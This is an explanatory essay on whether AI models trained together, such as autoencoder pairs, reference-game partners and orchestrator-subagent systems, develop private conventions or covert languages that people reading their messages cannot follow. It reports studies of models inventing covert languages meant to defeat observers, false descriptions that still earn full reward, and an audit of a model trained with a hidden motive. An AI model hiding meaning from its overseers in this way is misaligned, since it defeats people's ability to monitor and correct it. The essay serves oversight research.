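A model that never trained with the sender has had no chance to learn a private convention, so any information it gets from the descriptions must come from the ordinary use of English or from the subject itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave descriptions to separate models that had to recover facts known in advance, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On one classification test, the descriptions from Opus 4.6 raised accuracy only from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that the activations may not contain the missing information, so a small gain doesn't mean that the sender had encoded it privately.

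In a harder test, a Claude model audited another Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who could read the descriptions found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. Most attempts failed even with the descriptions, but the descriptions could hardly have helped an outside reader at all if their English had become a code between the two trained models.

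Training for longer doesn't always help such readers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained pairs based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked the original Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate reading descriptions of 4 to 8 activations than reading the text itself.

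Over the first 100 rounds of joint training, the descriptions improved on every test. Over the next 400, they got worse at revealing a book's period and the technique the model might have used to solve a maths problem, while the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that are more useful to the receiver may replace ones that help an outside reader. Those details could still be ordinary English. For example, a sender that quoted more of the original text might help the receiver without helping someone who wanted to know how the model reached its answer.

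### Starting a pair on false descriptions

If the reward doesn't distinguish true descriptions from false ones, a pair that starts with false descriptions might learn to use them. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, using Anthropic's released code. They trained one pair normally. For another, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but entirely false.

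One of the texts advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude's description traced arpilleras to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and included an invented list of workshop materials. But it correctly gave the text's last word as "wheat". Claude nearly always quoted the ending of a text correctly, despite the instruction.

Before joint training, the false descriptions were much less useful. A receiver trained on them scored 0.33 when it read Claude's text directly, compared with 0.61 for a receiver trained on normal descriptions. Joint training removed nearly all of this difference. To measure truth, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare descriptions of 1,000 new texts with the texts. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody can check whether it also describes the model's computation correctly.

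| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after joint training | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The pair that started with false descriptions learned to reconstruct activations almost as well as the normal pair, while over 99% of its claims remained implausible. The normal pair's claims also became much less accurate as it trained. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the decline in accuracy may depend on the model or training details.

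As in the two-button game, each pair's starting habits seem to have determined which solution it learned. Both pairs learned to describe activations in a way that worked, and each stayed close to the kind of description it started with.

The KL penalty may have contributed to this. The researchers changed little in Anthropic's configuration apart from the amount of data, so they probably kept the penalty. When the second pair was trained, the reference model would then have been the sender that had just learned to write false descriptions. The penalty would have discouraged the second pair's sender from diverging from that model, and so from becoming truthful.

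But two further experiments suggest that the penalty wasn't very strong. In one, the researchers ended every one of Claude's descriptions with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sender learned to add it reliably, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of its roughly 780 rounds. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. Only 9% of the sender's descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6% after 200.

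Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words about Carthage took up space the sender could have used to tell activations apart. False claims about fishing villages or exercise books can vary with the text, so they can help the sender do this. The reward therefore removes text that carries no information about the activation, but it can leave false text in place.

### Two explanations for the high score

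The researchers offer two explanations for how a pair could score so well with almost no true claims. One is that a few true details are enough, so the receiver can ignore most of the false claims. Claude quoted the last token correctly even when it had to write falsehoods, and earlier tests had found that the final paragraph, which covers that token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. To check this, the researchers trained another pair on only the final paragraphs of Claude's normal descriptions. That pair scored 0.67 after 540 rounds, close to the normal pair's 0.70.

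The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. They might match the text's general theme but get the details wrong, or Claude might tend to invent different things for different texts in a way the receiver can learn. The receiver would then depend on the false claims but interpret them differently from a person who took them literally.

Both explanations could be partly right. One text about resistance exercises broke off at "exer", and the false-start pair's sender described a book on exercise programmes and quoted "exer". There was no book, but the theme was roughly right and the final fragment was correct. A receiver could use both without a private code.

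The evidence is also mixed on which part of a description matters most. *NLA Thought Anchors*, a forum post, finds that the first sentence matters most, both for the reconstruction and for whether the description includes the target model's answer. The final token may therefore matter less in other models or on other kinds of text.

A reader asked what would happen if the pair started from quotations, so one of the researchers trained a new sender to copy the last 64 tokens of the text, which it did badly. After the warm start, the new pair scored 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal pair. After joint training it scored 0.67, which the researcher considered indistinguishable from the normal result.

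The new sender's descriptions looked different from the others. For a text about paleo diet recipes, it invented a passage about a paleo cookbook and ended it with the correct final token, "macaron". This was a quick experiment, and the researcher had limited confidence in it. If the result is right, normal summaries, false summaries and imitations of the source text all score nearly the same.

The results come from a small and fairly old model, and the pairs were trained on 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Even the normal pair was much less accurate than the pair based on Opus 4.6. The researchers report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 pair's claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. The Opus 4.6 pair explained less of the variance (0.61) than the normal pair, despite being more truthful. *some observations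 about nla explanations*, another forum post, also finds the descriptions from open models more superficial than those from Claude. It suggests that Claude's greater ability or a different training algorithm could be responsible.

### When a false claim amounts to a private code

Unlike delegation messages, these descriptions report a state and don't assign a task. The receiver's job is always to rebuild the activation, while a subagent has to work out its job from the message. It is also harder to compare the receiver with a competent person, because no person could read a description and write down the list of numbers that makes up the activation. Outside readers can only test whether the text conveys particular facts.

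The sender also has less information than an orchestrator that delegates work. It receives a single activation without the text that produced it, so it may have to guess at names and numbers. An orchestrator is given the question it splits up, so if it misstates part of that question, missing information is a less likely explanation.

False claims are therefore weak evidence of a private code unless the receiver depends on them. Suppose a description wrongly says that a text mentions King Jungjong, a Korean ruler. The receiver might ignore the claim, or it might infer that the text is about Korean history, as a person would if they knew that the sender often got names wrong. The name would have a private meaning only if the receiver had learned that it stands for something unrelated, such as a formal style.

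*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, an unreviewed forum post, tests whether receivers depend on details that are mostly false. The author trained a pair on Qwen 3.6-27B, and about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the text. With a frozen receiver, variance explained fell by 0.219 when the author swapped the specific details for others of the same kind, and by 0.072 when the author changed the topics and style but kept the details. On Anthropic's public models, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

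Without the swaps, the author's pair scored 0.413 and Anthropic's public models 0.712, so swapping the details removed roughly half of each score. The receiver clearly relies on specific details, and the author concludes that it relies on the false ones. But the swaps also changed the minority of details that were true. If those included the last words of the text, changing them could account for much of the loss. A swap can also mislead the receiver about the subject, which may lower the score more than removing the detail would. A better test would change only the claims a judge had found false and leave the quoted ending unchanged.

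Researchers could also swap receivers, giving the false-start pair's descriptions to the normal pair's receiver. If that receiver rebuilt the activations well, the descriptions would have to carry their information in a form both receivers could use, such as the quoted ending or the general theme. If it did much worse than the original receiver, the false-start pair would probably have developed its own conventions.

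A description can score well while explaining nothing, even if the receiver uses words in their ordinary way. In Šekrst and Geld's example, a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the receiver to find the right activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

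Chalnev independently developed a similar system. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Delegation has the same weakness, because a message can lead to the right work, and so earn the final reward, without describing that work.

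Researchers can reward truth directly when they can check claims against a source. The experiment in the forum post on false details added a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the original text. Over 800 further steps, the share that appeared there rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, and the variance explained rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. The share of unsupported details therefore fell by about a third and the reconstruction did not get worse, but more than half of the details were still unsupported at the end. The check counted only exact matches, so a false sentence could still be rewarded if it included a real name.

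Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge instead, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Fifty extra rounds of this training made the claims substantially more accurate with little harm on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout a long run, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. This remedy also works only if the judge has a text to check the claims against. An instruction to check the accounts isn't true or false, so a judge would have to compare it with what the subagent then does.

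## Pairs of language models whose shorthand people do not share

In the experiments so far, training changed the weights of the sender, the receiver or both. A pretrained language model can also adjust to a partner without further training, because it reads the earlier messages before writing the next one. Two copies of a model could therefore develop a private shorthand during one job and lose it when the job ends.

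People routinely develop shorthand with each other. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, give the example of a visitor who needs directions to the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building on the first visit, but only needs to hear "on the patio" on the second. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which one player describes a picture, the other picks it from a set, and the pictures recur over many rounds. According to *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), a pair has formed an ad hoc convention when it settles on accurate, stable descriptions that differ from the ones it began with. These conventions are specific to the pair. In games described in *From partners to populations* (2021), the sender goes back to longer descriptions when a newcomer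 replaces the receiver after six rounds.

### People and GPT-5 describing the same figures

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair worked with 10 tangrams, which are ambiguous human-like figures built from simple shapes. They played 50 rounds in five blocks, and each figure came up once per block. The partners swapped roles each round, and after each round both learned which figure the sender had meant and which one the receiver had picked. The results cover 109 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. GPT-5 had the same instructions as the people, plus notes on formatting.

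| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per message, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Down to about 30 |

The GPT-5 pairs ended up more accurate than the human pairs. Their messages barely got shorter, but they became consistent. By the last block, their descriptions of a figure overlapped with their previous descriptions of it about twice as much as people's did.

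In the first block, two copies of GPT-5 understood each other about as badly as GPT-5 and a person did. The copies' advantage over the mixed pairs grew during the conversation, which Jones and colleagues take as evidence of real conventions.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Once a pair repeats its descriptions almost word for word, the receiver can search the conversation for the same text and pick the figure that went with it last time. Vaduguru and colleagues worried about this shortcut in their own games, so they showed the receiver the pictures a second time in a new order. If GPT-5 relied on the shortcut, its 56-word descriptions had become labels, and their accuracy as descriptions no longer mattered much.

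A similar experiment had the opposite result. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), senders described 12 baskets in order while receivers chose from 16. The players could chat freely and kept the same roles for all four rounds. The 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies placed 92% of the baskets correctly in the first round and 77% in the last, while the 32 human pairs improved from 80% to over 90%.

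Part of the models' decline came from senders losing track of the task and starting to describe the baskets in the wrong order, not from misunderstood words. Zeng and colleagues had also set GPT-5.2 to answer without reasoning first. When they turned reasoning on, the pairs scored between 92% and 100% in the last round. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 with reasoning on low, so this difference may explain much of the conflict, though there were at most two runs per setting. In both studies, the models didn't become brief on their own.

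### Matching style without matching interpretation

In the tangram game, human pairs and GPT-5 pairs described the figures very differently. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", and 12% of their descriptions were purely geometric. Analogies made up 5% of the GPT-5 pairs' descriptions, and most of the rest listed shapes or combined shapes with analogies. Mixed pairs might therefore have failed because the partners described figures in different styles.

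To test this, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They tuned the prompt on games between copies of GPT-5. With this prompt, a description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of triangles and later shrink to just "leaping dancer".

A second experiment, with 142 people, tested the prompt in mixed pairs. Their messages were now about as long as those between people, and 59% of the people with this partner thought it was human. But accuracy was only slightly higher than with the original prompt and well below that of human pairs. Copies of GPT-5 using the new prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate with each other.

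A person would understand the words "leaping dancer", but the phrase only works if both players see the dancer in the same figure. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need shared biases in how they interpret what they see, which copies of a model get from having the same architecture and training data. A prompt can change how GPT-5 writes without changing which figure it interprets as a dancer. An orchestrator told to write briefly and clearly could still use phrases that a person reading its log would interpret differently.

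Memory is another possible explanation, because a model can look up every earlier description exactly, while a person has to remember 50 rounds. Pairs of different models help separate memory from shared interpretation, since both partners can look things up. In follow-up runs of the basket game, Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5. The pairs with Gemini began at 83% to 92% and fell to 50%, and the pairs with Claude never scored above 63%. These pairs consistently did worse than pairs of the same model, which fits shared interpretation. The support is weak, though, because there were only one or two runs each, and the Claude pairs did so badly from the start that they may have had trouble with the task itself.

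Zeng and colleagues also noticed that a GPT-5.2 receiver sometimes placed the right basket even though the sender had described it wrongly. They don't explain why. The receiver may have been lucky or worked it out by elimination. Or both copies of the model may have misperceived the basket in the same way, so that a description a person would call false seemed right to the receiver. If so, people could misunderstand a model's messages to its own copies even when the copies understand them, without any training together.

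### Languages that models invented on request

The models in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* were explicitly told to depart from English. A sender and a receiver saw the same 10 pictures in different orders, and the sender described one of them. The sender used ordinary English in the "natural" condition. In the "efficient" condition it first invented a concise language for the pictures, and in the "covert" condition it invented one that its partner could follow but an uninformed observer couldn't. The weights of the four models, which included GPT-4o, did not change during the experiment.

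Fifteen people then read GPT-4o's descriptions of made-up flags. The table compares their results with those of models that read the same kinds of description. None of the readers had the dictionary for an invented language. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| GPT-4o's description | Read by GPT-4o | Average of the four models | Read by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English, up to five words | 97% | 80% | 85% |
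| Efficient language, one word | 71% | 47% | 43% |
| Covert language, up to five words | 53% | 33% | 31% |

GPT-4o's lead over people grew from 12 points in English to 28 and 22 points in the invented languages. People did about as well as the average model, so their main disadvantage may have been that they were not copies of the sender. But GPT-4o was also the best player overall, so some of its lead probably came from skill. With the covert language, people still picked the right flag three times as often as they would have by guessing, so it was less covert than intended.

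The researchers asked for the codes, so their existence tells us little about what models do by themselves. Two other results arose unasked.

Models sometimes invented words without being told to. When limited to one word, GPT-4o made up a word for 46% of the flags, 14% of the photographs and 64% of the scenes of geometric objects. The meanings of some of these words, like "Surfdog", are easy to guess, while others, like "Varok", are not. With a limit of two words, GPT-4o almost never invented words, and the Qwen model never did it at all. The one-word limit seems to have caused the invention, and few delegation messages have to be that short.

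Second, copies of the same model partly understood each other's secret languages without exchanging dictionaries. When the sender and receiver each invented their own language, two copies of GPT-4o succeeded with 71% of the flags, while a GPT-4o sender and a Qwen receiver succeeded with 43%. Two copies of Pixtral, a smaller model, scored 71% on photographs with separate dictionaries and 72% with a shared one. A third copy that took the messages for ordinary English scored 12%.

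Perhaps copies that see the same pictures and the same request tend to invent similar dictionaries. The Pixtral result needs some caution because Pixtral scored only 17% on photographs with ordinary descriptions of up to 100 words, so it is unclear why a secret language should have helped it so much. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem, and suggests that two copies can share part of a code before they exchange any messages.

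### Training models to shorten their messages

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tested models without pictures. The sender described one of four everyday items, such as a bowl or a kettle, without using any of the items' names. Each item came up six times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B all failed to form conventions. Their messages often grew longer, and they kept introducing new words for the same item. Prompting made the messages both shorter and consistent only when the prompt spelled out the procedure, for example by telling the model to keep important words from its previous message.

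The researchers then trained Gemma and Llama on examples from 2,000 television scripts. When a character mentioned something again, the training favoured the script's shorter form ("the parade") over the original ("the Seattle Christmas parade"). A special marker also showed the model when it was returning to something already mentioned. Through changes to their weights, the models learned a general habit of shortening, but they formed each new convention within a conversation. In the picture game, joint training stored the pair's conventions in the weights themselves.

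Over the six repetitions, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Accuracy rose during the game and ended close to that of the original models, which used much longer messages. People shortened their messages more, to 17.3 characters.

The study doesn't show whether people could read the trained models' messages, because GPT-4o-mini was the receiver. A pilot with 49 pairs of people suggested that GPT-4o-mini is a fair substitute for a human receiver, but people wrote the messages in that comparison. The published examples look readable. The trained Gemma first described a kettle as "The metal thing with the handle that you put water in", then as "The metal pot with the handle", and finally as "The pot".

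Vaduguru and colleagues tested a trained sender with people. The sender, a version of Gemma 3 12B, wrote several descriptions of a picture, and they trained it to prefer the shortest one that a receiver model understood. The receiver had learned from captions people wrote, and its weights stayed fixed while the sender trained. In games with photographs, the sender's messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by 16%. By the fourth time a picture appeared, people also responded 52% faster.

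The training had to reward both success and brevity. A sender trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game. When the researchers trained a sender only for brevity, a GPT-5-mini receiver did little better than chance. So mixed pairs can form conventions, at least when the trained model is always the sender and is rewarded for brevity only if a receiver with ordinary English habits understands the message.

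### Shorthand that a newcomer can learn

Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to "check whether note 4 says the 2019 figures include subsidiaries", and a few messages later writes only "note-4 check, 2020". Someone who opens the log at that point won't understand the second message, but can see that something is missing and scroll up. The shorthand is less legible than the original request, but it is still faithful if the subagent does what a person who had read the earlier messages would do.

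In the earlier notation, let $T$ be the transcript so far and $o$ the rest of the context. A person's probabilities $H(a\mid m,o)$ are spread over several actions before they read $T$, but afterwards $H(a\mid m,o,T)$ is concentrated on the action the subagent takes.

By contrast, a familiar phrase with a new meaning can mislead a reader without seeming unclear. When a subagent answers the question about subsidiaries by recomputing the total, $H(a\mid m,o)$ puts most of its weight on the wrong action from the start, and the wording gives a reader no reason to scroll up. If the pair learned this use during training, scrolling up may not help either, because the transcript doesn't contain the change in meaning.

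Qwen identified 27% of GPT-4o's flags when it read the covert descriptions as English, and 94% when it had the dictionary. A description like "r2c2 k8c4" also obviously requires a dictionary.

Ordinary conversations have no dictionary, so a newcomer has to work out the shorthand from its history. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can do this with conventions that other people had formed. Newcomers who read exchanges from many games in random order picked the right figure out of 12 in 62% of cases, compared with 8% for guessing. They then chose 10 games with especially idiosyncratic shorthand and gave each newcomer every exchange from one game. Reading the exchanges in their original order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. People who had played in the game did even better, though they may also have tried harder.

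Reading a transcript therefore makes up for some of what an outsider missed, at least when people wrote it. Jones and colleagues didn't give newcomers the GPT-5 pairs' conversations, so we don't know whether reading those would also help. The mixed pairs give some reason to doubt it, because the people in them saw every message and every correct answer and still reached only about 70%.

Using a language model as the newcomer could give a misleading answer, because the model might fail to follow shorthand that a person could learn. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) describes earlier work in which vision-language models followed conversations between people. Even with the full history, the models did worse than human outsiders and didn't consistently improve from round to round.

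Some shorthand consists of familiar words. "The pot" is clear to anyone who knows the options are a kettle, a bowl, a butter dish and a set of dishes. Someone who sees only the last message would imagine an ordinary cooking pot and have no reason to doubt it. An innocent abbreviation can therefore mislead people who read a log that leaves out the earlier messages.

In many agent systems, the subagent starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's message, so it can't use a convention that exists only in an earlier conversation. If the orchestrator writes "note-4 check" to a new subagent, the subagent will probably understand it no better than a person would, and the job will go wrong in a way people can notice. But if training has stored a usage in the weights, every new copy of the subagent starts with it.

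## Systems that learn when and how to call subagents

If a model's weights can store a private meaning for ordinary words, it matters which models are trained when a system learns to delegate. Some developers train only the orchestrator. Others also train the subagents, and several recent systems use a single set of weights for both roles.

### One call from start to finish

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe every subagent by four parts:

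$$\Phi=(I,C,T,M).$$

$I$ is the instruction, $C$ the context the subagent may read, $T$ the tools it may use, and $M$ the model it runs on. The orchestrator never touches files or websites itself. It can only delegate or finish with an answer. In the accounting example, a call would go like this:

1. The orchestrator has the user's question and any earlier results, and it chooses to delegate.
2. It writes the instruction "check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries", attaches the notes to the accounts as context, allows a file reader, and picks a cheap model.
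3. The system starts a subagent that sees only the instruction and the context.
4. The subagent works through its steps and returns a short summary, references to any relevant files, and error messages if something failed.
5. The orchestrator adds this to what it knows and chooses again, until it gives a final answer.

The whole system should maximise expected success minus a weighted cost, $\mathbf 1\{\text{success}\}-\lambda\,\text{Cost}$. As in the earlier games, this formula doesn't include the wording of step 2.

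The delegation message here is $I$ and $C$ together, but the other two parts also affect what the subagent does. A subagent with a file reader but no spreadsheet tool is less able to recompute a total, so limiting its tools can prevent some misreadings. The choice of tools could also convey meaning. If an orchestrator learned to attach a spreadsheet tool whenever it needed a new total, the subagent could infer from the tool that it should compute one, even if the wording of the instruction stayed the same. A supervisor who read the instruction without the tool list would miss this signal.

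Ruan and colleagues trained their orchestrator without reinforcement learning. In one version, it learned to imitate expert delegation decisions, which raised its success on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, by 11.51%. In another, the weights stayed fixed while a second model edited the orchestrator's prompt using records of past runs, including their scores and costs. This raised success by 3.03% and cut the average cost by 18.5%. Neither method lets a subagent's odd response to a phrase directly reinforce that phrase in the orchestrator's weights. Results do influence the prompt edits, but a person can read those edits.

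### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of the agent swarm in its Kimi K2.5 model and kept the subagents frozen. It did so because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well, and because training everything at once tends to be unstable. Keeping the messages readable was not one of its reasons.

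Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field, uses Kimi's reward as its main worked example:

$$r=r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term scores the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because early in training it tends to do everything itself. The third rewards completed subtasks, so that the orchestrator can't earn the second term by starting subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so only the final result counts by the end.

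The finishing term checks whether subagents complete their subtasks, but it is a weak check on whether they interpret the message as written. For example, a subagent that is asked about subsidiaries but recomputes the total still counts as finished.

Kimi's training also penalises the orchestrator for moving away from the version that generated the current batch of attempts. Like the versions of GRPO that take the current model as the reference, this penalty doesn't keep the orchestrator close to the model it was before training.

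Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, also keep the subagents frozen. Their orchestrator first proposes a milestone, then writes a plan that splits the milestone into subtasks and assigns each one to a subagent. To judge a decision, the researchers go back to the same point in a run, let the orchestrator decide again, and play out the rest. Suppose a decision has $n$ continuations, of which $k$ end in a correct answer. Its performance reward is

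$$R_{\text{perf}}=1-\frac{B(k+1,\,2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\,n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed $n$ times out of $n$, given no prior knowledge of either. With four continuations, the reward is 0.50 for no successes, 0.78 for one, 0.92 for two and above 0.99 for four.

A second reward favours decisions that lead to cheaper runs. The third, a completeness reward, is 1 if the milestone or plan is well formed and executable, and 0 otherwise. A plan passes if it has all the required fields, its subtasks have no circular dependencies, every assigned subagent exists, and running it produces a result. This is the most explicit reward for well-formed subtasks among these systems, but it concerns structure, so a subtask such as "Check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries" passes whichever way the subagent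 reads it.

Other projects use the same division. According to Zhang, a system called Puppeteer freezes its subagents and trains an orchestrator to choose among them, using a critic model that estimates how good each choice was. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, treats orchestrators of frozen specialists as a separate type of design. Its example, AgentFlow, trains a planner and mostly freezes the modules that use tools, verify results and write the answer.

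*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewards a supervisor model for correct answers and for sending each medical query to the right category of subagent. Adding the routing reward improved both the routing and the answers. Each subagent could report only the kinds of evidence that belonged to its category, which leaves less room for an unexpected reading of the query. However, the routing reward doesn't measure how the subagent understood the query.

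### Training the subagents as well

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and a subagent as two separate models. Both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. The main agent's reward was 0.9 for a correct final answer and 0.1 for the right format. The subagent's reward had three parts:

$$R_S=0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.4\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\,r_{\text{expert}}.$$

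Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the main agent's score for its final answer, and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is a language model's rating of how well the subagent carried out its subtask. Output in an invalid format received no reward. Hong and colleagues chose the weights to balance two risks. A subagent that did well could lose reward for another agent's mistake if the final answer counted too much, or it could learn to get high ratings without helping if the rating counted too much.

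The rating might also help keep the subagent's reading close to plain English, although the researchers don't present it that way. Suppose a private reading of some phrase raised the chance of a correct final answer by 20 percentage points. The subagent would gain $0.4\times0.2=0.08$ from this, so the private reading would benefit it overall only if the judge's average rating fell by less than 0.16. A judge that compared the work with the instruction would probably take off more than that for recomputing a total when the question was about subsidiaries. But a judge that only looked for careful work might take off nothing, and would also be unlikely to notice a private use of "the 2019 figures" for the audited set.

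The main agent has no such term in its reward. Nor does the printed training objective for either model include a KL penalty.

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system for questions whose answer is a large table, such as all the national parks in New Zealand with their areas and founding dates. A single 4-billion-parameter model serves as both the lead agent and the subagents. The lead agent's only tool is a call that starts up to 10 subagents at once. Each subagent searches the web or a stored copy of Wikipedia and returns its final output without its reasoning.

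The reward mostly measures how many cells of the table are right. There are small bonuses for a valid format (0.1) and for opening at least one page (0.05), and a penalty of up to 0.1 for very long responses. None of these terms looks at the subtasks. The researchers compare each attempt at a question with other attempts at the same question,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Every token from every agent in the attempt then receives the same value $\hat A_i$.

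This setup is close to ideal for developing a private convention. If a subagent misreads a subtask and the table comes out better than usual, training makes the subtask's wording more likely in that situation, and the misreading more likely in response to it. The researchers leave out the records of subagents that ran past their limits, so that a good final answer doesn't reward those runs, but this filter doesn't catch subagents that did a different job from the one requested.

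The printed objective has no KL penalty here either. It does use clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set proportion, 28% for increases. But clipping doesn't limit the total change over many updates. Sixteen increases of 28% would take a token's probability from 1% to about 52%, and training ran for 150 steps, though the low learning rate makes such a rapid climb unlikely.

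Some models split off parts of their own reasoning in the same way. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), a model can issue a "spawn" command with a list of messages. Each message starts a child thread and supplies its context, and the parent continues once the children return their messages. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of this kind, specifies that the child threads run on the same model as the parent. Any training that changes how such a model writes subtasks could therefore also change how it reads them.

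| System | Which models train | Main reward | Check on subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | Orchestrator, by imitation | None | Match with expert decisions |
| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator | Final result | Subagents finish (early in training) |
| E3-Orch | Orchestrator | Final answer and cost | Plan is well formed and runs |
| M-GRPO (Hong and colleagues) | Both, as separate models | Final answer | A model rates the subagent's work |
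| WideSeek-R1 | Both, as one model | Correct cells in the table | None |

Zhang notes that OpenAI's public material on Codex and Anthropic's on Claude Code describe how subagents work in these widely used tools, but not whether the companies use reinforcement learning to train the coordination itself.

### What researchers measure, and credit for messages

After training, WideSeek-R1's lead agent started about twice as many subagents per question as the untrained model did in the same system (14.1 instead of 7.2), and the subagents made 83.9 searches instead of 23.3. Xu and colleagues also report the number of turns and the share of well-formatted answers, but not how the wording of subtasks changed or whether the same wording came to produce different work. Hong and colleagues scored their system on correct answers and correct format.

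Zhang's survey covers 84 works and sorts them by the smallest unit that receives reward or credit, from a single token up to the whole team. Twenty-three works assign credit to individual agents, ten to roles, eight to the orchestrator's decisions and five to turns. Only two assign it to individual messages. One rewards messages according to the outcome of a debate. The other, C3, is the only work in the collection that estimates what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message.

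The idea behind such an estimate is simple. If $h$ is everything that happened before the message $m$, the credit for $m$ is roughly

$$\mathbb E[R\mid h,m]-\mathbb E[R\mid h,m'],$$

where $m'$ stands for the alternatives. A message that rescues a failing job gets a high value, and routine chatter gets a value near zero. This is expensive, because the system has to replay the rest of the job for each alternative.

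Better credit for messages wouldn't by itself keep them in plain English. If "check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries" reliably makes the subagent recompute the total, and the job needs a new total, the sentence gets high credit. More accurate credit might help a private usage settle sooner, because the useful phrase would be credited separately from everything else in the attempt. But the same calculation could also reveal the usage. If replacing $m$ with a faithful paraphrase $m'$ sharply lowered the expected reward, that would suggest the wording of $m$ had an effect that its plain meaning didn't explain.

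Other systems give feedback on delegation without estimating the effect of each message. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) combines feedback on each subgoal with feedback on the whole task. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a subagent pause and ask the orchestrator to change its subgoal, context, tools or budget. During training, a model checks whether the problem came from the original delegation, such as an ambiguous subgoal, or from something else, such as the user changing their mind halfway through. If the delegation caused the problem, the model writes advice on how to improve it, and the orchestrator learns to make the decision it would have made with that advice. This training and the ability to pause together raised the success of small orchestrators by an average of 10% relative to other training methods.

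Unlike the other rewards, this one gives the orchestrator some incentive to write clearly. But the subagent judges what is unclear, so it won't complain about a phrase that confuses only people, or one that people and the subagent both find clear but interpret differently.

No work on whether delegation messages keep their meaning stands out in Zhang's survey, and none of its categories for rewards, credit or orchestration covers the question. This is limited evidence that no such study exists, because Zhang used no search terms for semantic drift, meaning or interpretability and describes the collection as curated, not exhaustive. The search covered arXiv, the ACL Anthology, OpenReview and project pages up to 4 May 2026, and combined "multi-agent LLM" with terms such as reinforcement learning, credit assignment, orchestration and agent swarm.

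### Why ordinary English might survive this training

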